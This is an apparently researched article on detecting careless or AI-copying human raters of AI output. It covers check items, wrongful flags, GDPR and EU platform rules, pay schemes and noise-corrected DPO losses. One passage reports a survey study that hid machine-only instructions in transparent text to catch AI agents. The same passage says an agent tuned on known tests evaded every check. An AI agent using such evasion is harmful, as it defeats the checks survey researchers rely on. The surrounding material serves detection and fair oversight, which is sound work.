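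IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, as feeling they were "getting paid to make AI worse". The contractor either paid no attention and chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that it mattered much because hundreds of others were rating too.

This behaviour would show up clearly on check items, unlike copying from a good model. If the contractor guessed on half the items and reversed a careful rater's answers on the other half, the expected score would be 32.5%. The contractor is partly right, because one person matters little in a large pool, but one person matters more when only two or three people label a topic.

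### How common AI use is

Estimates of how many crowd workers use language models differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise abstracts, a task that suits these models well. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated a rate of around 30% for a summarising task.

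In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. On Prolific, 8% of respondents admitted using AI or copied and pasted in ways that suggested it, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only about 50 people. Many of the Mechanical Turk accounts also had closely related internet addresses, so the people using them may have been working together.

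The newest figure is far lower and comes from direct observation. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to their records on the platform. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. They had used it for 1.00% of their 712,930 submissions, although 68.4% of the workers had done so at least once. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions.

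| Source | Work | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summarising, Mechanical Turk | Workers | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* | Summarising | Workers | about 30% |
| Xu and Malkin | Survey, Mechanical Turk | Participants | 83.7% |
| Xu and Malkin | Survey, Prolific | Participants | 8% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | All kinds of study, Prolific | Submissions | 1.00% |
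| Sehgal and colleagues | All kinds of study, Prolific | Workers who had ever used ChatGPT | 68.4% |

The 1% figure may be too low for people who rate AI output. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and about three quarters of the people who donated them also used another AI service more than once a month. AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid submissions, and judging code is both slow and well paid. But the study included only regular ChatGPT users, which may have raised the rate.

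Their results also show that workers use AI for more than writing. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55.1% included AI help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude or an evaluation. Prolific's own AI detector covers only free-text questions. Workers were paid for 99.6% of their assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI.

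### Detecting a copied verdict

Most known signs of AI use depend on written text, and a rater who only clicks on one of two programs leaves none. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use, most often because of an AI-like style or unusually fast work. The paper concludes that reliable detection in such answers is not yet feasible.

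Speed is also a doubtful sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin expected suspected AI users to finish sooner, but their median time was 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Xu and Malkin mainly identified suspected AI users by checking whether they had copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere. A rater can choose a program without pasting anything, so the developer can at most see that the rater copied the task. Raters might also copy code for a good reason, such as to run it.

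Suspected AI users in that study also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, although three leading chatbots answered it correctly. Of the suspected users, 67.4% got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that these people had AI write the long answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Ordinary check items would catch a rater who did that, but not one who consulted the model on every question.

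A developer could also collect code items that popular AI models get wrong but careful people usually get right. On 20 such items, a careful rater who is right 75% of the time would almost never get five or fewer right. A guesser would score that low 2% of the time, and a rater copying a model that is right 10% of the time would do so 99% of the time. Findeis and colleagues built pairs on which AI judges without tools scored below 50%, which suggests that such items exist. But the developer would have to replace the items whenever the models improved, and would not know which model a rater used. Some people may also be misled by the same style that misleads the models, so a low score would justify a closer look but would not prove copying.

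AI agents, which can fill in a form on their own, leave more traces. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested survey respondents for unnatural typing and hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Between 6% and 41% of respondents, depending on the platform, failed at least one of the five most effective tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. The researchers warn that these tests may miss people who consult AI and then answer themselves.

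*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* found that asking workers not to use AI, or making it harder by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved its use, but workers who were asked not to use it left more essential information out of their summaries. Preventing AI use also does not make careless raters careful. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave plainly poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

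### Check items that raters recognise

A rater who can recognise check items can answer those carefully and guess on the rest. Some items stand out from ordinary work. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) gives the example of a question about the third word on a page. Others become familiar through reuse or because raters tell one another about them. Liu and colleagues' paper on golden questions cites earlier work showing that annotators can defeat this kind of check by colluding.

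Raters can pass the checks much more easily by sharing answers when the stock of check items is small. Suppose each rater sees 40 items drawn at random from a stock of 200. Together, ten raters will have seen about 89% of it. If they remember the answers and share them with a colleague who guesses on everything else, that colleague would score about 95% on the checks and 50% on ordinary work. With a stock of 2,000, the ten raters would have seen about 18%, and the colleague would score about 59% on the checks.

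Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how much knowing the checks can help an agent evade them. Their tests caught every agent that outside experts had built without seeing the survey, but never caught an agent whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them. That agent cost $6.23 and took 22.5 minutes per survey, so using it on a survey that paid $1 would lose money. Cost would be a weaker deterrent in specialist rating work, where 22.5 minutes of work can pay far more than $6.23.

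The remedy is to keep producing new items from the project's current work. A program can generate and test pairs for recent coding requests, and the developer can retire each pair after showing it a few times. Alternatively, the developer can use Oleson and colleagues' 2011 method, in which a program alters work that already has a trusted label and people audit the kinds of alteration it may use. For code, the alterations could be planted bugs.

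*A Glimpse Far into the Future* shows that large stocks of checks are practical. Its researchers made 11,290 different checks for a task in which workers decided whether descriptions matched pictures, and placed three at random among every 58 judgements. They deliberately made the mismatches obvious, such as "A very tall sailboat" for a woman in a white dress. New items like these prevent memorisation, but workers could still recognise them as checks because they are absurd. A developer can test whether raters recognise reused items by comparing their scores on new and reused items of the same difficulty. A rater who gets 95% of the reused items right but only 60% of the new ones has probably seen the answers before.

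Fresh code items do not help if raters learn that the developer checks only code. A rater who judges code carefully and guesses on everything else would meet the panel's standard indefinitely. The developer so needs to include other checks, such as clear-cut items and repeated pairs, throughout the rest of the work.

### Which checks catch which raters

The table assumes that raters cannot recognise the checks and that each rater sees enough of them.

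| Kind of rater | Code check items | Clear-cut items on tone or safety | Same pair twice, sides swapped | Comparison with other raters | Code items that AI models get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught if most others are careful | Weak evidence |
| Unskilled at code | Caught, mainly on hard items | Missed | Caught only if they guess | Partly caught | Weak evidence |
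| Biased | Caught if the bias conflicts with the right answer | Caught if the bias conflicts with the clear answer | Caught only if they favour one side | Caught unless others share the bias | Caught if the bias conflicts with the right answer |
| Passes work to an AI system | Missed if the AI is accurate | Missed | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Caught while the AI still fails them |
| Deliberately chooses the worse answer | Caught if they do it on code | Caught if they do it on these topics | Missed | Caught if several others judge the same pairs | Low score, but easily mistaken for AI use |

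## Wrongful flags: how often they happen, whom they harm and how to prevent them

Each of these checks will sometimes flag a careful, competent rater. In the earlier test of 40 check items, where the developer flags anyone with 28 or fewer right answers, a careful rater has a 1.2% chance of being flagged. Because most raters in an ordinary pool are careful, even this small risk can make wrongful flags a large share of the total.

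### One flag in four

Take a pool of 1,000 raters, 50 of whom guess half the time. On average the developer flags 34 of the 50 (68.8%) and 11 of the 950 careful raters (1.197%). A quarter of the flags are therefore wrongful, even though the test goes wrong for only one careful rater in 84. The proportion depends heavily on how common half-guessing raters are:

| Half-guessing raters in the pool | Correct flags per 1,000 raters | Wrongful flags per 1,000 raters | Share of flags that are wrongful |
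|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 12 | 63% |
| 2% | 14 | 12 | 46% |
| 5% | 34 | 11 | 25% |
| 10% | 69 | 11 | 14% |
| 20% | 138 | 10 | 7% |

The developer doesn't know the first column in advance but can estimate it from the number of flags. If F is the share of the pool that is flagged, the share of half-guessing raters is roughly (F − 0.012) / (0.688 − 0.012). A pool of 1,000 that produces 12 flags may contain no careless raters, because 1,000 careful raters would produce about 12 flags.

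The chance that a flag is wrong also depends on the rater's exact score, so a developer who treats all flags alike loses information. A score of 28 is 17 times as likely from a half-guessing rater as from a careful one, but careful raters outnumber half-guessing ones by 19 to one in this pool. A rater with exactly 28 right answers is therefore slightly more likely to be careful than not (53%). That chance falls to 13% at 26 right answers and to 2% at 24.

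These figures hold only if the answer key is correct and careful raters get 85% of the items right. If either assumption is wrong, most flags will be wrongful. In the next table, the share of half-guessing raters is still 5%.

| Situation | Chance of flagging a careful rater | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Share of flags that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as planned | 1.2% | 34 | 11 | 25% |
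| 10% of the key reversed | 15% | 41 | 144 | 78% |
| Careful raters get only 75% right | 28% | 44 | 271 | 86% |

The estimate based on the number of flags fails in the same situations. If a tenth of the answers in the key were reversed, the developer would see 185 flags and conclude that 26% of the pool were guessing half the time, when only 5% were. A sudden rise in flags is a reason to examine the check items before examining the raters.

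The developer also gains less by removing a flagged rater quickly than the word "careless" suggests. By the earlier formula for random errors, 100 labels from this pool are about as informative as 95 from careful raters. That loss is worth reducing, but it is small enough to leave time to investigate a flag properly. Speed matters more when a rater's errors all favour one kind of answer, or when the rater supplies most of the labels in a small area.

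### Testing week after week

If the developer gives every rater a new set of 40 items each week, a careful rater has a 47% chance of getting at least one flag in a year (1 − 0.988⁵²). In the pool of 1,000, about 440 careful raters would get a flag during the year, along with nearly all of the 50 half-guessing raters. About nine in ten flagged raters would therefore be careful.

Few projects could run this test weekly on code, because 40 items take about four and a half hours. Monthly tests are more realistic, but a careful rater would still have a 13% chance of being wrongly flagged within a year.

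Repeated testing lets the developer be more lenient on each test, because a rater who guesses will keep getting low scores. With the line at 25 instead of 28, weekly tests would flag only about 2% of careful raters in a year. A single test would catch only 30% of half-guessing raters, but eight tests would catch 94%. The sequential test has the same advantage if the developer sets its limits for the whole period.

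Both calculations assume that the test results are independent. They aren't for a careful rater whose items are harder than the developer thinks, because the difficulty lowers the rater's expected score on every test. If that rater can expect to get 75% right, they will be flagged every three or four weeks on average, and the repeated flags will look like proof of carelessness.

### Who gets the wrongful flags

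Wrongful flags caused by bad luck are spread evenly over careful raters, but those caused by a mistaken standard fall more heavily on some groups. Suppose that 850 of the 950 careful raters work in Python, where careful people get 85% of the items right, and 100 work in Rust, where they get 75% right. If the developer uses the same cutoff for everybody, it will wrongly flag about ten of the Python raters and 28 of the Rust raters. The Rust raters are about a tenth of the careful raters but receive nearly three quarters of the wrongful flags. If Rust raters are hard to find, the developer will also struggle to replace the ones it loses.

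Time limits can also lead to wrongful flags. A rater who runs out of time on a quarter of the items and has to guess can expect to get 76% right, and has a 22% chance of being flagged. In the results, these guesses look like carelessness, but they happen because of the time limit the developer set. Raters who run code on their own machines may also be flagged because of their equipment, since a correct program may time out on an old laptop even though it passed easily on the server that produced the answer key.

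Survey evidence suggests that short time limits are common in this kind of work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 in-depth interviews. Among workers who had an average estimated time for each task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said that they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. These are workers' own assessments, collected by organisations that campaign on their behalf, and nobody compared them with the quality of the work. But a developer whose reference panel had proper training and plenty of time should not assume that its raters had the same.

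Raters who spot faults in the answer key are also at risk of wrongful flags, even though they could help correct it. Suppose the rating form lets raters say that neither program works. In eight of the 40 items, the program that passed the tests has a subtle bug that they missed, so neither program is correct. An expert notices all eight bugs, says that neither program works, and loses eight points. An ordinary careful rater misses the bugs and gets the point whenever they choose the program that passed. If the expert is right on 95% of the other 32 items, their average score is 30.4 out of 40, compared with 34 for the ordinary rater. The expert's chance of a flag is 7.4%, six times the ordinary rater's.

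### What a flag can cost the rater

A flag harms a rater through the consequences that the developer or its supplier attaches to it, such as lost tasks, withheld pay or a closed account. Many raters have little money to spare if this happens. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A two-week suspension while somebody reviewed a flag would cost that worker $870. Of the respondents, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance. The report describes loss of access to work as one cause of workers' money problems, and unclear evaluation metrics as one way they lack control over their work.

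Raters may not learn that they have been flagged. Two thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks to appear, mostly without pay. If a platform sends a flagged rater fewer tasks without saying why, the drop looks like a slow week, and the rater doesn't know there is a decision to contest.

On Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing platform, a client who rejects work doesn't pay for it, and the rejection lowers the worker's approval rate, which other clients use to decide who may see their tasks. A single client with a faulty answer key can therefore do lasting damage by rejecting a whole batch. If a worker with 500 approved tasks and no rejections has a batch of 30 rejected, their approval rate drops to 94.3%, which shuts them out of every task that requires 95%.

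On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands against Scale AI, a data company that has freelancers train and evaluate AI models on its Outlier platform. According to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow workers on the platform and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. They also allege that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer. AFP's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale* adds that noyb accuses the company of making workers go through repeated biometric identity checks. No regulator had ruled on these allegations when noyb filed them.

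Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". In Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said it had disclosed its practices to workers and required their consent, and that it used standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people accurately. It said the tool for recording screen activity was used only on certain projects, where contributors opted in and switched it on themselves.

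The complaints are mainly about surveillance and contain little about wrongful flags, but the unanswered requests for data are relevant because raters who cannot see their own records cannot show that those records are wrong. Pay is also relevant because bonuses for fast work reward the haste that check items are meant to detect. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for the research collective DiPLab, told Reuters that workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. At the pace of the developers in the study of code preferences, 200 comparisons would take almost 23 hours, though many of the platform's tasks may have been much shorter.

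Raters who are removed soon after joining may also have worked largely without pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier workers in five countries said their hours in training and meetings were mostly unpaid.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may do with a flag. Article 22 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person may still ask for a human to intervene, may give their own view and may contest the decision.

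The largest penalty for breaking this rule came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case with the Dutch authority and describes the practice in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, with no human involved in the decisions. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, and the Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped it.

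Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, explains that Uber's offence was to deactivate drivers based on their scores without human involvement, since the GDPR prohibits neither scoring drivers nor deactivating them. A rating platform that closes an account whenever the score on check items falls below a threshold would be doing much the same thing. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how the automatic decisions worked. *Uber fined €825M* (IO+, 2026) links that finding to Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which require a company to tell people about such processing.

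Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and would appeal, and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A rater's flag is easier to review than a driver's because a rater's score comes from an answer key that the developer can rerun, while a driver's rating comes from customers. A developer therefore has less excuse for leaving out the review.

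Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their own data, and it can apply outside Europe. Okinyi and Oyange (2026) describe how content moderators who worked for outsourcing companies in Kenya and Nigeria used the GDPR to obtain employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements that nobody had given them. A rater could use the same right to ask for their scores and the reasons for a flag. If noyb's account is right, the experience of the four Outlier workers suggests that this remedy is slow.

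### The Platform Work Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is a newer European law that deals with platforms directly. Its third chapter covers "algorithmic management", the use of software to assign, monitor and judge work. Under Article 10, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Under Article 11, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and, if the worker asks for a review, reply in writing within two weeks. It must also give written reasons if it refuses to pay for work.

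The directive can apply to people who rate AI output. According to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a digital labour platform is a service that operates at least partly at a distance by electronic means, responds to a client's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential component, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. Arthur Cox's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), by an Irish law firm, says that this includes online work such as remote micro-tasks, and that the platform can have its headquarters anywhere as long as people do the work in the EU. The directive would therefore cover a rater in Lisbon who works for a Californian platform, but not one in Nairobi.

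A developer that employs its own raters and gives them work directly may not count as a platform under the directive. Littler notes that the directive still covers platform work when workers are hired through an intermediary, but it may be unclear whether the developer or its supplier has to give the reasons. Often the supplier has the contract with the rater and the developer has the answer key, so the contract between the two companies should set out who reviews a flag and who sees the evidence.

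Check items may also affect a rater's employment status. Under the directive, the law presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) points out that these facts include automated monitoring and decision-making. A platform that calls its raters independent contractors, but tests them continuously and removes those who score badly, is creating evidence that they are employees.

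Whether raters can rely on these rules depends on where they live, because a directive takes effect through national laws. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to pass them. Stawiska reported for EUobserver that only four had met the deadline (*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). The Hungarian news site 444 names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published work plans (*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch had counted only three, leaving out Lithuania, and reported that eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft (*EU*, 2026).

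The European Commission can now take the late states to court. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for delays with a different directive. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies throughout the EU. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026, but it binds only countries that ratify it.

The Commission's summary, in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, lists workers' rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest those decisions. These are sensible rules for a developer to adopt everywhere, because a review corrects the same statistical errors inside and outside the EU, and running two procedures would save little.

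### From a flag to a decision

The following procedure would meet the main requirements of both laws and remove most wrongful flags before they did any harm:

1. Record the flag, but leave the rater's pay and access to tasks as they are.
2. Have an engineer check the key on the items that the rater got wrong.
3. Give the rater a second, paid set of items that nobody in the pool has seen.
4. Ask the rater for an explanation.
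5. Let a person with the authority to dismiss the flag decide the case.
6. Send the rater the reasons in writing.
7. Offer an appeal to someone who took no part in the decision.
8. Pay for all work that the rater completed before the decision.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because a second test corrects little besides bad luck. In the pool with 50 half-guessing raters, suppose the developer retests everyone with a flag and drops the flag of anyone who gets 31 or more of the 40 new items right. On average, fewer than one of the 11 wrongful flags remains, and 30 of the 34 correct ones do. But if careful raters can expect to get only 75% right on both sets, 152 of the 271 wrongful flags remain after the retest. If a tenth of the key is reversed in both sets, 55 of 144 remain. The retest would then seem to confirm flags caused by a mistake in the standard.

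Checking the answer key in step 2 doesn't take long when the key is at fault. If a tenth of the key's answers are reversed, 39% of the errors recorded against a careful rater are correct answers. A flagged rater has at least 12 recorded errors, so an engineer checking them all would expect to find four or five faulty items. The engineer should also compare the rater's results with the panel's results for the same language and difficulty, because unusually hard items make a test unfair even when the key is correct.

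The second set should match the rater's usual work in language and difficulty, and its items should again be mixed, unmarked, with ordinary tasks. The time limit should match the panel's. Retesting each of the 46 flagged raters for four and a half hours would cost about $3,100 at the $15 an hour that the median US data worker earned, and perhaps several times as much for experienced programmers. That is a small expense for a project with 1,000 raters.

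Asking the rater can uncover causes that statistics would not reveal, such as a screen that cut off long programs, an instruction that the rater read in a reasonable but unintended way, or a week of illness. It is more useful to have the rater judge two or three of the disputed items again and talk through the code than to ask for a defense of past choices, because Wu found that people often don't notice when the software presents a rejected answer as their choice. A competent rater can usually point to the line of code that determines which answer is right, and sometimes that line shows that the key is wrong. Some people explain themselves badly, particularly in a second language, so a poor explanation should not count for more than the scores.

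In step 5, a reviewer who approves every flag in a few seconds is not exercising judgement. The reviewer needs the disputed items, the panel's results on them, the retest and the rater's explanation, and enough time to read them. A developer can check its reviewers much as it checks its raters, by occasionally including a flag that rests on items whose key is known to be wrong. If a reviewer confirms that flag, the developer knows that the reviewer did not look at the programs.

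The written reasons should give the number of items, the rater's score, the score that careful people get on the same items, the retest result and the kind of error, such as accepting most broken programs. A rater cannot contest a reason as vague as "low quality." If the appeal succeeds, the developer should restore the rater's access, make up lost earnings and delete the flag from any record that other projects use, because a flag left in a supplier's database could keep the rater off the next project.

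Raters' pay should not depend on the outcome of the check. A rater who guessed on half of the pairs still judged the other half, and the developer cannot tell which pairs were guesses. Withholding pay also gives the developer a reason to welcome wrongful flags, because each one lowers the bill. The exception is fraud that the developer can prove, such as one person working under several names, which requires a different kind of evidence than a low score.

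### How much to keep secret

Developers have a good reason not to reveal which tasks are checks, because raters who share the answers can pass while guessing on everything else. A developer may also worry that giving written reasons for flags will reveal the check tasks one appeal at a time, and that people who plan to cheat will appeal most often. Some suppliers go further and instruct reviewers not to tell contractors why they suspect them of using AI, according to the internal documents that Cox obtained for 404 Media.

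The argument for secrecy is strong for the individual check items but weak for almost everything else. Raters can know that checks exist, roughly how many there are, what score careful people get and what happens after a low one. None of this helps them recognise a check item, so the only reliable way to be careful on the checks is to be careful on every task. Someone who knew that the threshold for a flag was 28 could plan to guess on a fifth of the tasks, with a 15% chance of being flagged. But a few dozen items can hardly detect that much guessing even when the rater doesn't know the threshold.

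After a decision, fairness requires giving up some secrecy about the items too, because a rater who is about to lose an account can't answer a charge based on evidence they have never seen. The developer can show the misjudged items during the appeal and retire them afterwards. Each case uses up a dozen items or more, which would be expensive to replace if experts had to write them by hand. When a program generates and tests the replacement pairs, most of the cost is in auditing them.

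Complete secrecy also makes faulty answer keys harder to find. Expert review can miss many faults, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. Raters who read both programs closely and got a check item "wrong" are best placed to notice a fault in it, but they can report it only if the developer tells them their answer was marked as an error.

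## What to do with a flagged rater and the labels already given

Once a reviewer confirms a flag, the developer has to decide separately what to do about the rater and the labels the rater has already supplied. If a rater misread the instructions for a month, that month's labels are wrong, but the rater may do good work once someone explains the instructions. A rater who secretly copied a chatbot's verdicts on code may have to leave, even though most of those labels are right.

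### Feedback, different work or removal

The kind of error a rater makes is a better guide to the right response than the score. A lenient rater who accepts 11 of 20 broken programs needs to see some of those programs and hear why they fail. The developer can give this feedback using check items it is about to retire. Testing the rater on 40 new items will then give some idea of whether the feedback worked. One pass proves little, though, because a rater who was partly guessing and had not changed would still reach the pass mark of 28 about 31% of the time.

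A rater who is unskilled at one kind of task may be good at another. If the rater meets the panel's standard in Python but scores near chance in Rust, the developer can stop sending them Rust tasks. If the developer wants to move the rater from code to judging tone, it needs clear-cut check items for tone, because a low score on code is no evidence of skill at other tasks. *How Humans Help LLMs* lists exhaustion and lack of expertise as common reasons for poor labels. Shorter shifts may help a tired rater more than training.

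Removing a rater makes sense when they keep guessing after feedback and a retest, reverse answers on purpose, or repeatedly hide their use of AI. The rater should get the written reasons and the appeal described in the previous section.

### Threshold bonuses and pay that rises with accuracy

The developer can also change how much careful work earns. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a rater who chooses a care rate η by weighing money against effort, and a company that maximizes the value of the labels minus what it pays for them. The shortfall is the value the company loses because it sees only the results of n monitored tasks and can't observe η and pay for it directly.

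| Scheme | What the rater earns | For large n, the shortfall is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold bonus | A base wage, plus a fixed bonus for passing at least k of the n tasks | 1/√(I n log n) |
| Linear pay | A base amount, plus a sum proportional to the share of tasks passed | 1/(I n) |

Here I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one monitored task reveals about the care rate. In this model

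I = c² / (1 − c²η*²)

where c measures how clear-cut the items are, as before, and η* is the care rate the company would choose in the ideal case. With η* = 0.95, a code item that careful raters get right 85% of the time (c = 0.7) has I = 0.88. Comparing the rater with an expert on mostly close pairs (c = 0.2) gives only 0.04, so one such code item is worth about 21 of those comparisons. Going from 40 monitored tasks to 160 cuts the shortfall to 25% of its former size under linear pay and to 43% under a threshold bonus.

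A bonus for reaching a threshold is less effective because it mainly motivates raters who are close to the threshold. If raters get $100 for 31 or more right answers out of 40, someone who always guesses almost never gets the bonus, someone who guesses half the time gets it 12% of the time, and a careful rater gets it 93% of the time. Going from always guessing to guessing half the time therefore adds about $12 to average pay, while going from there to full care adds $81. Linear pay with the same overall gap between always guessing and full care would add about $47 at each step. Careful raters' pay would also depend less on luck, with a standard deviation of about $15 instead of $25.

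The result depends on several assumptions. Raters must dislike risk, and extra care must take at least as much effort at high levels of care as at low ones. They choose their care rate η freely between 0 and 1, apply it equally to every task, and have independent results. The company must know enough about their preferences to predict how they will respond. If raters don't mind risk, linear pay reaches the ideal with any number of monitored tasks. If they can choose only among a few fixed care rates, an earlier result the paper cites favours threshold bonuses. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't show which scheme would be better with 40 items.

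The model covers only effort, but an unskilled rater can't earn more by trying harder, and any pay for accuracy on code also rewards copying from a good AI model. A modest linear bonus on top of the full wage, announced in advance, would keep some of the benefit without withholding pay for finished work.

### Correcting the loss for random errors

The developer can keep the flagged rater's labels as they are, drop them, have someone else relabel the pairs, weight the labels by the rater's estimated reliability, or keep them and change the loss used in training.

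Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a loss of the last kind. Let L(A, B) be the ordinary loss for a label that says A beat B, and suppose that errors reverse labels with probability ε. The corrected loss should, on average over right and reversed labels, equal the ordinary loss on a right label. Call it x when the label says A and y when it says B. Then

(1 − ε)x + εy = L(A, B)

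(1 − ε)y + εx = L(B, A)

The first equation applies when A is the right answer and the second when B is. Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes y and leaves

x = ((1 − ε)L(A, B) − εL(B, A)) / (1 − 2ε)

In one example pair, A is right, the reward model gives A a 90% chance of winning, and ε is 0.2. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the label is A and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it is B.

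| Recorded label | Probability | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.8 | 0.105 | −0.627 |
| B (reversed) | 0.2 | 2.303 | 3.035 |
| Average | | 0.545 | 0.105 |

Averaged over right and reversed labels, the corrected loss equals the loss on a right label. The correction makes every label pull harder on the scores, by ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one third here, without identifying which labels are reversed. The pull of a right label rises from 0.10 to 0.43, and that of a reversed one from 0.90 to 1.23. The right labels still outweigh the reversed ones because there are four times as many of them. But if a reward model memorised individual labels instead of learning from many similar pairs, the correction would make it learn the reversed ones more firmly.

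Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the right answers and reversing 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, a language model trained with ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while one trained with the corrected loss reached 0.99, the same as with clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, the correction raised the final result from 0.78 to 0.94.

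These conditions were favourable because the errors were random, their rate was known, and the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that the corrected loss slowed the decline in performance, which was still noticeable at the higher reversal rates.

### When the correction makes things worse

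If the developer assumes a flip rate e, the reward model learns the preference

(p′ − e) / (1 − 2e)

where p′ is the recorded preference. This is the earlier flip-rate formula solved for the true preference. With a true preference of 0.9 and a true flip rate of 0.2, p′ is 0.74.

| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
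| 0.20 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.30 | Above 1, which is impossible | Grows without limit |

It is safer to estimate too low than too high. An estimate that is too low leaves some of the damage in place, but one that is too high exaggerates differences and can make training unstable.

The correction fails when errors are systematic, even with a good estimate of the average error rate. In the earlier example of raters who always choose the polished program, the recorded preference for the working program was 0.45 instead of 0.9. Correcting for a flip rate of 0.2 lowers it to 0.42. The correction multiplies every lead by 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, so it widens the lead in a reversed ranking and can never restore the right order.

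Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data left out of training. Check items provide a more direct estimate. If careful raters are right with probability a and the flagged rater scores s on the same items, then

ε = (a − s) / (2a − 1)

A score of 28 out of 40, with a = 0.85, gives ε = 0.21, but the confidence interval for that score puts ε anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.43. Pooling raters with the same problem narrows the range. For example, 50 raters who guess on half their items, with 40 items each, would give an estimate of 0.25, plus or minus about 0.03. The developer should calculate ε from the retest results, because the scores that triggered the flags include some bad luck and would make it too high. The estimate, like the scores, applies to work other than code only if the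 problem is carelessness.

### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They used four datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2) with between 8,677 and 160,800 training pairs each. In their main tests, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with DPO. They then tried the two most promising cleaning methods on four other language models and with seven other training methods.

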